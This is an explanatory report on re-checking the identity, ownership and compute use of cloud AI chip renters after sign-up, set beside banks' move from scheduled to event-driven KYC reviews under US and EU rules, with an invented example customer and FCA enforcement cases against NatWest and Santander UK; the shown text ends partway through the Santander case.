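# Re-verifying cloud compute customers after sign-up

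## What a sign-up check establishes, and how it goes out of date

In a know-your-customer (KYC) check, a business finds out and verifies who a customer is, who owns it and what it wants the service for. The law requires banks to make these checks as part of customer due diligence, a wider duty that also requires them to monitor the customer for as long as the relationship lasts. Companies that rent out AI chips usually make only a sign-up check, when the customer opens an account. Re-verification means checking again later, because the customer may have changed since the provider approved it.

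### Renting AI chips

Training a large AI model takes a lot of computing power, or compute. Some developers buy chips and build data centres for them, but many rent the hardware remotely from companies such as Google, Amazon and Microsoft, according to the AI-safety training organisation BlueDot. Under this arrangement, called infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the provider owns and runs the machines and the customer installs its own software on them. The provider knows how many chips a customer has and for how long, but does not normally know what the customer is using them to compute.

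Customers in a hurry rent on demand, and Massed Compute's sales page, *Rent NVIDIA Cloud GPUs On Demand*, advertises hourly rental with a one-hour minimum, no contract and a set-up time of about 90 seconds, which leaves little time to study company records. Customers with longer projects reserve capacity instead. EconoTimes' *Nvidia's B200 Rental Data Covers Spot and Fixed-Term Contracts* (2026) lists one-year and two-year terms for the B200, a recent Nvidia chip. An index of actual transactions put the rental price of the older H100 at $2.74 per chip-hour in mid-October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

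Compute also passes through resellers, firms that rent from a provider and rent on to others. The original provider may then see only one account for fifty users. Anyone with spare capacity can easily rent it out. Nanos, Harshe and Kruse (2026) wrote in *ClusterMAX 3.0*, a rating of chip-rental firms, that supply had "gone to zero".

### Who wants renters identified

The most pressing reason at present is export control. The United States has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Egan and Heim (2023) pointed out in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that Chinese firms could rent the same chips through the cloud with no formal oversight. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, responded in November 2026 with a rule to stop customers from getting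 round the restrictions through data centres in third countries (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026).

Cybercrime is the older concern. Attackers rent servers, use them and replace them before investigators arrive. In *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a draft rule on identifying foreign cloud customers, BIS added that foreign resellers might not track their customers' identities at all, in which case a court order for a customer's name would produce nothing.

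Another aim of verifying customers is to oversee large training runs. Egan and Heim wanted the government to know who was training the most capable models, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that providers refuse compute above a set threshold to anyone they have not verified. In the US, this aim lost some of its legal basis in January 2025, when another order revoked Executive Order 14110, which had called for reports on foreign customers' large training runs. However, a March 2026 notice in the Federal Register kept the national emergency over cyberattacks in force.

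These aims call for different facts, so a check designed for one can be nearly useless for another. An export-control officer needs to know where the customer's ultimate parent company has its headquarters, a detective needs a person who can be found, and someone overseeing training runs cares most about how much compute is used and for what.

### The check, step by step

Tarnholt Imaging is an invented customer, a Danish company whose two founders each own half. In March 2025 it asks a US provider for 64 H100 chips on a one-year contract, to train software that reads lung scans. At the October 2026 price, the chips would cost about $126,000 a month.

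Cloud companies told BIS that they had no common practice for checking the person opening an account, and that they usually required an email address and a payment method. The 2024 BIS draft would have added a name, a postal address, a telephone number, the source of payment and the internet addresses used to reach the account. It would have let providers verify a foreign customer through documents, other means or both, as long as they reached a "reasonable belief" about the customer's true identity.

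Egan and Heim also list company records that the provider would compare with government registries: proof of incorporation, legal form, registered office, directors, board members, articles of association and a tax number. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), written mainly for chip sellers, flags customers founded after October 2022, when the controls began, and companies with almost no presence online.

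The provider then looks for the owners, and there are two things to find. A beneficial owner is a human being: in the 2024 draft, anyone who holds at least 25 percent of the customer or exercises substantial control over it. The ultimate parent is the company at the top of the chain. Tarnholt has two beneficial owners and no parent. (Five founders with a fifth each would all fall under the 25 percent line, and the provider would have to fall back on the vaguer test of control.)

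Once the provider has the names, it searches for them on the lists of restricted users, whom the law bars from using the compute or allows to use it only under licence. These lists include the US Treasury's sanctions list and BIS's Entity List of firms under export restrictions. Addresses are worth searching too, because BIS treats a customer that shares premises with a listed firm as a warning sign.

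Last, the provider asks what the chips are for, which is the weakest step. Egan and Heim concede that a customer's stated purpose is difficult to verify, partly because some providers sell "confidential compute", which makes it technically impossible for them to see the customer's data. Training a model and running a finished one can both use many chips, so the size of an order may not show which one the customer plans to do. The type of cluster and the way its chips connect, which the provider knows from the order, give some indication.

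Tarnholt passes the sign-up check. The provider now has good reason to believe that, on one day in March 2025, a real Danish company with two known owners and no listed associates wanted 64 chips. The provider has only Tarnholt's word that the chips would be used to read lung scans.

### What changes afterwards

Five kinds of fact in a customer's sign-up file can go out of date: who owns the customer, who uses the account, how much compute the customer uses, what it uses the compute for, and which lists and rules apply to it.

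In August 2025 the founders of Tarnholt sell 70 percent of the Danish company to a Luxembourg holding company owned by an electronics group in Shenzhen. Tarnholt keeps its name, registration number, directors and credit card. Nothing in the provider's system changes, even though the customer now has an ultimate parent in China. If the Shenzhen group had instead bought the holding company after this sale, its purchase would not have changed even Tarnholt's own list of shareholders.

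That winter, engineers from the new parent receive logins. Tarnholt also finds that it has chips to spare and rents a quarter of them to another start-up, which makes it a reseller. If a thief used a stolen password, the user would also change, without any decision by Tarnholt. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a company seeking case-by-case review of a licence to export certain chips to China must describe the buyer's KYC procedures and name the intended remote users in China and several other countries. Even an official list like this goes out of date, because it names the users intended at the time of the application.

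In spring 2026 Tarnholt's order grows from 64 chips to 1,024. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives a formula for what this means in computing work:

compute = peak operations per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

An H100 peaks at roughly 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. If the chips run at 40 percent of that rate around the clock, 64 of them perform about 6.6 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations in a 30-day month, and 1,024 perform about 1.1 × 10<sup>24</sup>. The chips are also now training a general-purpose language model for the parent company, a change of purpose that no register records.

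The last kind of change can happen without the customer doing anything. Suppose the Shenzhen group is on the Entity List. On 30 September 2025 BIS expanded its controls from certain listed firms to their affiliates, which could have brought Tarnholt under them. Six weeks later, *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) suspended the expansion for a year, and *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) has since prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027. These controls concern exports of goods and technology, and rented access is a separate legal question. But a provider that screens customers by export status would have had to change its answer on Tarnholt twice in six weeks, and may have to change it again in January 2027.

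The remote-access rule of November 2026 does apply to rented chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a licence for chips bound for a data centre that gives companies with Chinese headquarters or parents more than 12,000,000 of total processing performance (TPP), counted across all such customers. TPP multiplies a chip's operation rate by the bit length of the operation. Tarnholt's original 64 chips total about 1 million TPP and its 1,024 chips about 16 million, so by November Tarnholt alone puts its provider over the limit.

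### Three ways to check again

Proposals for re-verification differ mainly in what sets off the second check.

| Design | What starts it | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled refresh | A date, such as every one, three or five years | New copies of the sign-up evidence and a new search of registries and lists |
| Event-triggered re-screening | A change in a defined fact, such as an owner, a legal name, the amount of compute rented or a list | Feeds from registries and list-keepers, contract amendments, notices from the customer |
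| Behaviour-triggered review | A pattern of use that does not fit what the provider knows of the customer | Telemetry (usage data such as chip hours, power draw and network traffic) and a record of the use expected |

A scheduled refresh is the easiest check to run but the slowest to detect changes. If Tarnholt's provider refreshes every March, it learns of the August 2025 sale after seven months. If it refreshes every three years, it learns in 2028. If changes happen at random times, the average delay is half the interval between refreshes. Banks have begun to replace most of their scheduled refreshes with continuous data feeds and triggered reviews, an approach called perpetual KYC.

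Event-triggered re-screening can be much faster, but only if the provider learns of the event. The BIS draft would have required providers to identify every new beneficial owner added to an account in the same way as the person who opened it. For Tarnholt, this works only if the contract requires the company to report a sale or the provider buys registry data that would show one. When a sanctions list changes, the provider can rerun the names it holds without asking anybody, but it holds only the names of two Danish founders, so the search would find no match if the Shenzhen group were added to the list.

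Providers bill customers for the compute they use, so they know when a customer's order grows. Egan and Heim propose that providers track each customer's total and start the KYC process before the customer reaches the compute threshold. However, a customer can divide its work among several providers, each of which sees only its own part of the total. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* concludes that providers would probably need a way to share information. Egan and Heim warn that US antitrust law may restrict such sharing between competitors.

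Behaviour-triggered review looks for changes in use that the contract does not show. Tarnholt might keep to its 64 chips but start training where it had promised only to run finished software, or send large amounts of data to a country it had never mentioned. Egan and Heim count both among the signs worth watching, and a provider can detect them without reading the customer's files. The review depends on the sign-up check, because a provider that never asked what the chips were for has nothing to compare the usage with. Customers can also try to disguise their work. Software can distinguish AI training from other work when customers cooperate, but according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), nobody has systematically tested it on customers who make their workloads look like something else.

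The provider has the same responses available whatever starts the review. It can ask the customer for an explanation, which will settle most innocent cases. A hospital contract, for example, would explain a sudden need for chips. It can cap the account at its current size while it waits for the answer. It can suspend access, whereas a chip seller cannot recall a chip after export. It can also report the customer to the authorities or close the account. The 2024 draft would have required providers to set out in advance when a customer may keep its access during verification, when the account closes, and how a legitimate customer who fails the check can obtain redress.

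### When the first identity was false

All of this assumes that the sign-up check was correct. Suppose instead that the two founders were never the real owners and had lent their names to the Shenzhen group from the start. There would then be no change of ownership to trigger a review, and a yearly refresh that asks for the same passports and company papers would approve Tarnholt every time. Re-verification can catch a false identity accepted at sign-up only if it uses new evidence.

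If a check lets through one false identity in ten, repeating it on the same documents will let through the same ones. A second, equally accurate check that relies on unrelated evidence would leave one in a hundred.

Such evidence has to come from outside the customer's own file, such as an extract that the registry sends directly, the bank account behind the payments, or the places people log in from. The 2025 BIS guidance recommends site visits or independent auditors to confirm the attestations of data centres that buy chips, and a provider could do the same with its largest customers. The 2024 draft would have required providers to keep a description of the identity evidence, how they verified it and how they resolved any discrepancy, for two years after the account closed or was last used. With that record, a second reviewer can see which evidence the provider has already accepted and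 ask for something else.

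## How banks moved from scheduled to event-driven reviews

Banks re-check their customers because criminals can launder money through an account that was harmless when it opened, or that only looked harmless. For a long time, most banks did these checks on a fixed schedule. Many would now rather wait for a sign that something has changed, and US law gives them more freedom to do so than EU law does.

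### Reviews by the calendar

A bank gives each new customer a risk rating, which sets the date of the next review. According to Romeo's *Always-On Compliance* (2025), a bank might review high-risk customers every year, medium-risk customers every three years and low-risk customers every five. Some commercial banks use intervals of one, two and three years instead, according to EY's *Reassessing know your customer refresh*. Deloitte's *The continuous Know Your Customer (KYC) journey* lists intervals from six months for some very high-risk customers to more than five years for a low-risk consumer.

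Corporate customers take the most work to review because their legal structures are complicated. Dedicated teams go through large numbers of files by hand and write to customers for new information. EY's *Shatter the hourglass* (2020) reports that banks typically ask a customer for documents more than once, and that the process can take months.

Retail banks ask for less. They often put a prompt in online banking, and many rely on "negative consent", treating the details on file as current unless the customer changes them. Wealth managers may accept a periodic statement from the financial adviser who knows the client.

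EY illustrates the weakness of scheduled reviews with two invented restaurants that became customers of a bank in 2019. The first has only a ten-year loan and is rated low risk, so its review is due in 2024. The second also has a current account and a cash vault and is rated medium risk, so its review is due in 2022. In 2020, the second restaurant's use of the vault changes sharply and sets off three alerts. The bank still waits until 2022 to review it, and then does the same full check that the first restaurant gets in 2024.

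EY would have the bank review the second restaurant when the alerts come in and ask whether the extra cash has an ordinary explanation, such as praise from a food critic. The bank would not review the first restaurant until it had a reason to, for example if the owner asked to add a signatory and mentioned that the business had changed ownership.

### How perpetual KYC works

Industry leaders disagree widely about what perpetual KYC is, according to KPMG's *A More Dynamic Approach to KYC* (2024). But EY, Deloitte and KPMG, which all sell advice on introducing it, describe similar systems.

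The bank begins by connecting its customer files to sources that may show a change. Deloitte lists company registries, watchlists, newspapers, court and credit records, and the bank's own transaction data. Dun & Bradstreet, LexisNexis, Moody's and Thomson Reuters sell some of these feeds. The bank also has to match names to tell whether a company in the news is its customer or another firm with a similar name, and whether two of its departments hold files on the same customer.

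Software then compares each incoming event with a set of trigger rules. EY's 2020 paper sorts the triggers into five groups: signs of higher risk, changes in the products a customer uses, changes in the bank's own policy, changes in basic customer data, and new people or companies connected to the customer. The rules also set how much work each event requires. EY's examples range from a spelling correction to the end of the customer relationship.

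| What the bank learns | What happens next |
|---|---|
| An address now has "Street" where the file has "St." | The software corrects the file and closes the case |
| The customer has a new beneficial owner | The bank updates the ownership part of the file |
| The customer uses its accounts very differently from before | The bank repeats the full KYC check |
| The customer works in an industry that the bank does not serve | The bank ends the relationship |

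Tarnholt, the invented Danish company, was sold to a Luxembourg holding company in August 2025. If Tarnholt's bank has a feed from the Danish company registry, the new shareholder appears there and matches a trigger rule. The software cannot settle the matter, so it passes the case to an analyst. The analyst looks up the Luxembourg company, finds the Shenzhen group behind it, checks the new names against the sanctions lists and reconsiders the risk rating, without anyone asking the founders for their passports again.

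Automatic closure saves the most work, but it also lets a badly written rule do the most damage. A change of address is trivial unless a sanctioned firm shares the new address, so the software has to search sanctions lists before it closes the case. Draft guidelines from AMLA, the EU's new anti-money-laundering authority, would let firms close monitoring alerts automatically only where the automated analysis had found nothing suspicious or unusual and no other important sign of risk, according to CMS's *AMLA publishes draft guidelines on ongoing monitoring under Article 26(5) AMLR*.

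Most designs also keep a fallback date, on which the bank reviews the customer even if no trigger has fired. EY expects most institutions to keep scheduled reviews, often annual ones, for their highest-risk customers and to rely on triggers for the rest. An early review can move the fallback date, since a bank that updates the whole file in June gains little by repeating the work in a review scheduled for September.

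Few banks had got far with perpetual KYC by 2023. KPMG cites a survey by the industry group 1LoD in which 66 percent of firms placed themselves at an "embryonic" stage, 34 percent reported significant progress, and none had mostly implemented it. KPMG expected the shift to take another five to ten years.

### The US rule: update when there is a reason

The US Treasury's financial-crime unit, the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), issued its Customer Due Diligence Rule in 2016. Before the rule took effect in May 2018, US banks did not have to know who owned their corporate customers, according to FinCEN's *Exceptive Relief from Requirement to Identify and Verify Beneficial Owners* (2026). The rule requires a bank to identify everyone who owns 25 percent or more of a corporate customer, and one person who runs it. Someone acting for the customer certifies the names, and the bank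 verifies those people's identities. The bank can therefore confirm that a named owner is a real person but miss an owner who was left off the form.

The rule sets no timetable for updating customer information. Banks must maintain and update this information "on a risk basis", and the duty to update arises when their normal monitoring reveals something that bears on a customer's risk, such as a possible change of owner. FinCEN said in an August 2020 FAQ, which EY quotes, that there was "no categorical requirement" to update on a continuous or periodic schedule. The one-, three- and five-year cycle was an industry custom. EY writes that banks hesitated to give it up because they feared their supervisors' reaction and did not know how the change would affect their control of risk.

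Under the 2016 rule's one rigid trigger, a bank had to identify and verify a corporate customer's owners every time the customer opened another account, however recently the bank had last done so. FinCEN had considered account opening a convenient time to get current information. The Bank Policy Institute, a trade association, objected in 2020 that customers routinely open several accounts on the same day and that reconfirming the owners each time had no apparent benefit. The Institute of International Bankers made a similar complaint in 2022.

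FinCEN gave way in stages. In 2018 it let banks reuse the owner information they held if the customer confirmed that it was still accurate and the bank knew of no reason to doubt it. In the same year it exempted some routine renewals, including rolled-over certificates of deposit and safe-deposit box rentals. On 13 February 2026 it dropped the requirement to repeat the check at every new account. Banks now have to identify and verify owners on three occasions:

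- when the customer opens its first account;
- when the bank knows of facts that would reasonably call the earlier information into question;
- when the bank's own risk-based procedures call for it.

On the third occasion, the bank may rely on its old information if the customer confirms, orally or in writing, that it is up to date. The bank must keep a record of the confirmation. If the customer cannot confirm the information, or the bank has reason to doubt it, the bank must identify and verify the owners again.

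FinCEN conceded that the repeated checks "may generate useful information", but considered them increasingly out of step with a risk-based approach. It also cited a presidential order on cutting the cost of regulation. The relief order contains no estimate of how many changes of ownership the old requirement had uncovered. Opening an account is a poor sign that a company has new owners, but the bank always knows when it happens.

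On 17 November 2026 FinCEN proposed to write the relief into the rule itself. Comments are due by 19 January 2027, according to WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026). The proposal would also confirm that banks may ask about immigration status and work authorisation where other risk factors warrant it, and would stop them from accepting a taxpayer number instead of an owner's Social Security number. WilmerHale, a law firm, welcomes the change in frequency and sees little value in collecting the same information repeatedly. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which supervises many US banks, supports the proposal. Its chairman, Travis Hill, expects banks to use the flexibility to focus on the greatest threats (FDIC (2026)).

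A separate April 2026 proposal would make customer due diligence part of a bank's general internal controls instead of keeping it as its own "pillar", according to Venable's *Federal Regulators Propose Major Reforms to AML Requirements* (2026).

### The EU rule: triggers and a latest date

The EU kept scheduled reviews and added reviews triggered by events. *Article 26 Ongoing monitoring of the business relationship* (2024), part of the EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Regulation, ties the interval between updates to the customer's risk. The maximum is one year for higher-risk customers, to whom banks must apply enhanced checks, and five years for everyone else. The law has no equivalent of the old three-year class for medium-risk customers, so a bank may move them to five years if it can justify the longer interval to its supervisor.

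A bank must also review a customer's information, regardless of schedule, when the customer's relevant circumstances change or the bank learns a relevant fact about the customer. It must do the same in any year when it has a legal duty to contact the customer about its beneficial owners or under the EU's rules on tax cooperation. Banks must check regularly whether sanctions apply to their customers or the customers' owners, and check again whenever the authorities add a new name to a sanctions list.

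The regulation entered into force on 9 July 2024, but most of it applies only from 10 July 2027 and one part from 10 July 2029, according to EU Monitor's *Regulation 2024/1624*. A draft technical standard, published as Springlex's *Article 33 Entry into force*, would let banks update existing customers' files in order of risk, within the same one-year and five-year limits, instead of all on the first day. Another article of the draft, Springlex's *Article 23 Customer identification data updates in low-risk situations*, comes close to perpetual KYC. Updates for low-risk customers would depend on whether their circumstances have changed, whether an event has made an update necessary and whether the bank has seen suspicious activity, though the five-year maximum would still apply.

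AMLA (2026) opened more detailed draft guidelines for comment on 3 June 2026, and CMS, a law firm, expected a final version in the last quarter of the year. The triggers for a review include a change of identity, ownership or legal status, unusual behaviour or transactions, bad press, a customer's move into prominent public office, and a change in its finances or business. Banks could update a file from official registers, commercial data suppliers, other regulated firms or the customer's own confirmation, if it was good enough to assess. An expired passport would not automatically require a new copy. If a low-risk customer had done nothing new since the last update, the bank could make its periodic review lighter.

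The EU supports its review triggers with a matching duty on companies. Under *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024), a company must report any change in its beneficial owners to a central register within 28 calendar days and verify its information at least once a year. The report must describe every company in the ownership chain, and the companies and people in that chain must give the reporting company the information it needs.

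If Tarnholt's founders sold in August 2027 instead of August 2025, a bank with a feed from the register could know by the end of September. A bank that had last reviewed Tarnholt in March 2027 and relied only on the five-year maximum might not find out until March 2032. The duty also covers a sale higher up the chain, such as another group buying the Luxembourg holding company, although the Danish authorities might struggle to enforce it against owners in Shenzhen.

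If a bank cannot complete its due diligence, it must end the relationship and consider reporting the customer. AMLA's draft would let it suspend or restrict transactions first. A second check can also warn a suspect. A bank that doubts the stated owners would normally verify the senior managers' identities instead, but the regulation forbids this if it might tip off the customer. In that case, the bank must record the steps it has taken.

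Other authorities also aim to keep customer files current but leave firms more choice in how to do it. Deloitte cites the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets anti-money-laundering standards, as one source of the duty to update customer information according to risk. Finansinspektionen, Sweden's financial supervisor, says firms must continually assess whether their customer data are sufficient and up to date and whether each customer's risk has changed. Firms must also compare each customer's transactions with what they expected, and follow up more thoroughly on high-risk customers.

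EY finds no international consensus on the minimum, so a bank with branches in many countries has to satisfy the strictest of them. Don Johnson of EY told Romeo that global banks cannot rely entirely on triggers, partly because some jurisdictions require periodic reviews.

### What the reviews cost and what they find

The best-known evidence against scheduled reviews comes from EY's 2020 paper, which reported that at one institution fewer than 0.1 percent of these reviews changed how the bank managed the customer's risk. EY's examples of such changes include a higher risk rating, a deeper investigation, a report of unusual activity and the end of the relationship.

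EY does not name the institution or explain how it counted, and it earns money from banks that replace their scheduled reviews. The figure may mean that very few customers had changed in a way that mattered, or that the reviews missed changes because they relied on the same company papers each time. In the second case, triggers that draw on those papers would do no better.

The count also leaves out useful corrections. A review that replaces a former owner's name with the new one may not change the risk rating, but the next sanctions search will use the right name. EY's later guide uses a broader test and counts a review as "productive" if it leads to an important update to the account, more suspicious activity reports or a new risk rating. It doesn't give the percentage of reviews that meet this test.

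The cost figures come from sellers too. Romeo reports estimates by PwC, another consulting firm in this market, that KYC can take up to 3 percent of a bank's operating costs and that automation can cut the cost of KYC by 60 to 80 percent. For a medium-sized bank, PwC puts the annual saving at $14.4 million on corporate customers and $13.2 million on retail customers. If those savings are 60 to 80 percent of the bank's KYC costs, it was spending $18 million to $24 million a year on corporate customers and $16.5 million to $22 million on retail customers. These figures don't give a cost per review because the number of reviews is missing. The estimate also covers automation in general, and a bank can automate its reviews while keeping them on the same schedule.

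The cost argument against scheduled reviews is fairly convincing, though. Paying people to reread thousands of unchanged files is bound to be expensive, and the banks that pay for it agree on this with the consultants who sell the alternative. It is less certain how much a bank saves after buying the feeds and rebuilding its systems. Deloitte calls the cost of implementation potentially "daunting" and expects the savings in the long term. Since no firm in the 2023 survey had mostly implemented perpetual KYC, large savings figures are more likely to be projections than results.

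False alarms are even harder to judge, because the guides from EY, Deloitte and KPMG give no false-positive rate for triggers and don't report how many alerts lead to action. Deloitte writes, without giving a number, that many alerts may be wrong when a bank keeps transaction monitoring separate from KYC, because the monitoring software lacks the information that customers gave the KYC team.

To see why these rates matter, suppose a hypothetical bank has 100,000 low-risk business customers, and 100 of them change in an important way each year. Its triggers catch 90 of those changes but also flag 2 percent of the other 99,900 customers, or 1,998. Analysts would then review 2,088 cases a year, about 4 percent of which would involve an important change. Reviewing every customer once every five years would mean 20,000 reviews a year. The triggers could therefore cut the caseload by about 90 percent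 even with about 96 percent of alerts being false, but the bank would miss ten important changes a year.

In the EU, the same bank would save far less. Even if every alert led to a full update and restarted the customer's five-year period, the bank would still have to do about 19,000 scheduled updates a year, assuming the alerts fell on customers at random. To save more, it would have to make each update cheaper, for instance by comparing the file with the official register and writing to the customer only if they differed.

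The evidence on catching criminals is much weaker than the evidence on cost. None of the figures from EY, PwC or KPMG compares the number of money launderers banks caught through triggers with the number caught through scheduled reviews. Suspicious activity reports come closest to such a measure, but they record suspicions that may never be confirmed. In a summary of its April 2026 proposal, FinCEN (2026) acknowledges that the existing rules on banks' anti-money-laundering programmes set no standards for effectiveness. A bank can therefore satisfy the rules without showing that its reviews find criminals.

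In April 2025 the consulting firm Capgemini launched a test environment in which banks can try out perpetual KYC and demonstrate it to managers and regulators. Ivar Lammers, who heads financial crime prevention for wholesale banking at the Dutch bank ING, praised it to Romeo as a way to respond quickly when customers' behaviour changes. His endorsement reflects what ING hopes for, but it isn't evidence of how many criminals perpetual KYC would catch.

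### What the triggers miss

Banks often lack data that would show a change in a customer's circumstances. In a 2023 poll that KPMG cites, 43 percent of firms struggled to source the right data. Deloitte finds the gaps widest for very rich people and the private companies that hold their investments, since little information about them is public. Johnson, who sells this kind of work, told Romeo that reliable trigger sources were "not widespread".

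Sanneh (2026) notes in *Fincen moves to rewrite banks' due diligence requirements* that the US government has eliminated most of the beneficial ownership reporting it used to require from US companies, though banks must still identify their customers' owners. The final rule revising the reporting took effect on 14 August 2026, according to NASCUS's *Treasury and FinCEN Proposed Rules, Comment Letters, and Summaries*. In the same year, the government relaxed its requirements for repeated checks by banks, so it cut back a record that could have shown when a check was needed just as it reduced the routine checks.

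Where data is poor, the consultants recommend combining scheduled and event-driven reviews. EY accepts that monitoring cannot capture every risk event, and suggests manual checks or, for some low-risk customers, accepting the gap. Both EY and Deloitte advise banks to try triggers first on lower-risk customers. This is a sensible way to avoid an expensive mistake, but it is a weak test of the triggers, because customers whose details rarely change will set off few alerts and leave few changes for the triggers to miss.

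Customers who don't report changes are a harder problem. Under negative consent, if a company has changed hands and ignores the bank's message, the bank treats its old owners as confirmed. Under the US relief, a dishonest customer can confirm the old owners by phone. Banks reply, in effect, that asking more often would not help, because a customer who lies once will lie again at the next account opening. They have a point, since scheduled reviews also depend heavily on what the customer provides. As a safeguard, FinCEN requires banks to check again when they know of facts that cast doubt on the old information, but someone other than the customer has to supply those facts.

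Banks also disagree with regulators about how large a change must be to count. AMLA's draft would have firms detect activity that "materially" deviates from expected behaviour. The Electronic Money Association, which represents payment companies including PayPal, Revolut and Stripe, objects in its *EMA response to Consultation Paper on the Draft Guidelines on ongoing monitoring* (2026) that countries will interpret the word differently, and asks AMLA to describe the outcome it wants. The association welcomes the principle that an early review may reset the date of the next one, calling this an important foundation for firms that rely on continuous monitoring.

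The Electronic Money Association's other objections concern harm to innocent customers. The draft sets no time limit on a suspension while the firm waits for missing documents, so a customer could lose access for a long time over a minor gap in its file. The association also wants firms to remain free to examine payments after they have gone through, because checking them beforehand would delay legitimate ones while staff investigated alerts. It adds that some risks become visible only across several transactions. However, if firms wait to check, the first suspicious payments will already have left the account.

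Finally, a bank that relies on triggers has to explain why it hasn't reviewed a customer. With scheduled reviews, an examiner can see from the file when somebody last checked it. With perpetual KYC, a file that nobody has touched for four years may belong to a customer that has not changed, or to one whose registry feed stopped working. Deloitte advises banks to keep audit logs to show examiners how they have monitored each customer. A log can prove that the feed was running, but not that the triggers covered the right changes. To check this, a bank could keep doing full scheduled reviews for a random sample of customers and count the changes that the triggers missed.

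## Three banks that missed a change in the customer

Banks rarely publish what their reviews miss, but if a miss is bad enough, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how banks behave, may publish the dates and sums. In its cases against NatWest, Santander UK and Nationwide, the way customers used their accounts stopped matching the banks' records. The FCA picks cases where something went wrong, so they are weak evidence of how often banks miss such changes, but they show in detail how banks miss them.

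A bank's staff may not notice that an account no longer matches the file, or they may notice and let the account carry on as before. Better data and triggers can help staff notice a change, but more alerts are of little use if the bank ignores what it already knows.

### NatWest and the gold dealer

Fowler Oldfield was a small gold dealer in Bradford. NatWest first turned it down as too risky, then accepted it in November 2011 after the relationship manager, the employee responsible for the customer, resubmitted the application. In *Regina (The Financial Conduct Authority) -v- National Westminster Bank Plc*, Mrs Justice Cockerill (2021) said the bank expected the company to have sales of about £15 million a year and to pass no cash through NatWest. The bank rated the company high risk and told the manager to check after six months that the account was running as expected. No record shows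 whether the manager did so.

The no-cash condition did not last long after the account opened. In December 2011 the company joined NatWest's bulk cash scheme, and it was soon making regular withdrawals. New directors joined that month and again in July 2012. NatWest's own policy required a review each time, but the bank carried out neither. The first annual review was due by November 2012, but neither it nor any later one took place.

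Until autumn 2013, money mostly arrived electronically and left as cash. Then the flow reversed. Fowler Oldfield deposited £148,760 in cash in November 2013, £1.2 million in February 2014 and £2.4 million in June 2014, and at the peak it brought in up to £1.8 million a day. Over about five years it deposited £365 million, of which £264 million was cash. At the expected rate, the total would have been about £75 million. (About £67 million of the deposits came after 23 June 2016, when NatWest was already helping the police.)

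The type of payment gave an earlier warning than the amount. Sales of £15 million a year come to £1.25 million a month, and the cash deposits alone did not pass that level until April 2014. A rule that flagged large cash deposits from a customer who had promised none could have caught the change in November 2013.

NatWest reviewed the company that month because two more directors had joined, but the analyst apparently did not compare the file with the transactions. In December NatWest re-rated customers in bulk and moved Fowler Oldfield from high risk to low. This was probably because an earlier clean-up of industry codes had changed the company's recorded trade from "precious metals" to "wholesale of metals and metal ores", though NatWest could not say for certain. The manager raised the rating to medium in April 2014, and it did not return to high until March 2016.

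Between November 2013 and June 2016, staff filed 11 internal reports about the company and the monitoring software raised 10 alerts. Employees at a cash centre in Washington, in north-east England, worried about the number of Scottish banknotes and a musty smell that suggested the cash had been stored for a long time. Some branches took in millions without reporting anything, even when the cash came in bin bags that tore under its weight.

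The analysts handling these warnings could not see the relationship manager's system, and they did not ask for the customer's KYC file or risk rating. They relied on the manager's explanations, worked under pressure to close alerts within 30 days, and did not consider the earlier alerts together. In 19 investigations between the change and March 2016, no analyst recorded assessing whether the company's explanation was credible. Each alert the analysts closed made the next one less likely, because the software adjusted its alerts based on the result. The software also recorded cash paid in at cash centres as cheques, which it checked less strictly. The FCA said this affected many other customers.

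Despite the 21 warnings, the bank mostly failed to detect the problem, rather than failing to act on it. The analysts who received the alerts did not have the customer's file. The manager did, but trusted the customer.

On 30 June 2014, the manager recorded a "significant" change in Fowler Oldfield's business model with "significant money laundering implications". NatWest did not review the customer until March 2016, even though the National Crime Agency asked the bank about the company three weeks after the manager's note. The reviewer then accepted that so much cash was "common to the sector". By the end of June 2014, Fowler Oldfield had deposited about £9.8 million in cash since the change. It deposited about £191 million more before West Yorkshire Police told NatWest of their investigation in June 2016. If NatWest had closed the account promptly after the manager's note, it could have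 kept out roughly 95 percent of the cash.

Cockerill fined NatWest £264.8 million, in the first criminal conviction of a bank under the UK's money-laundering regulations. She started from the £287.8 million deposited during the period of the offences and took off 40 percent, mainly because the bank had not itself laundered money. She then doubled the result, added 15 percent and deducted a third for the guilty plea. NatWest had earned about £400,000 in fees from the company and lost more than that on a loan to it.

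### Santander UK and the translation company

In May 2013 a company opened an account at a Santander UK branch 40 miles from its office. It described itself as a translation service and expected to deposit £5,000 a month. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2022), it was really a money transmitter, a type of business that Santander considered high risk and did not want as customers. The UK company register listed it under financial intermediation, and its web address contained "FX", the usual abbreviation for foreign exchange. The branch employee had both facts on paper but opened the account as standard risk.

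Strictly speaking, the customer's business had not changed. The company had described it falsely, and for five months its account activity matched that description. It would probably have given the same answer if sent the form again, but its payments showed that the description was false.

| Date | What happened | Passed through the account so far |
|---|---|---|
| November 2013 | Software raises an alert after transactions exceed £1.5 million in a month | |
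| 3 March 2014 | An analyst investigates, suspects money laundering and recommends closure, but nobody carries it out | £26 million |
| September 2014 | A second alert leads to the same suspicion, and the analyst assumes that closure is under way | Over £86 million |
| February 2015 | After a report from staff, analysts decide that the activity fits a legitimate money transmitter, but refer the account for closure because the bank does not want such customers | |
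| 30 April 2015 | A committee decides to close the account | |
| September 2015 | Staff find the account still open, and a law enforcement agency asks the bank to keep it open | |
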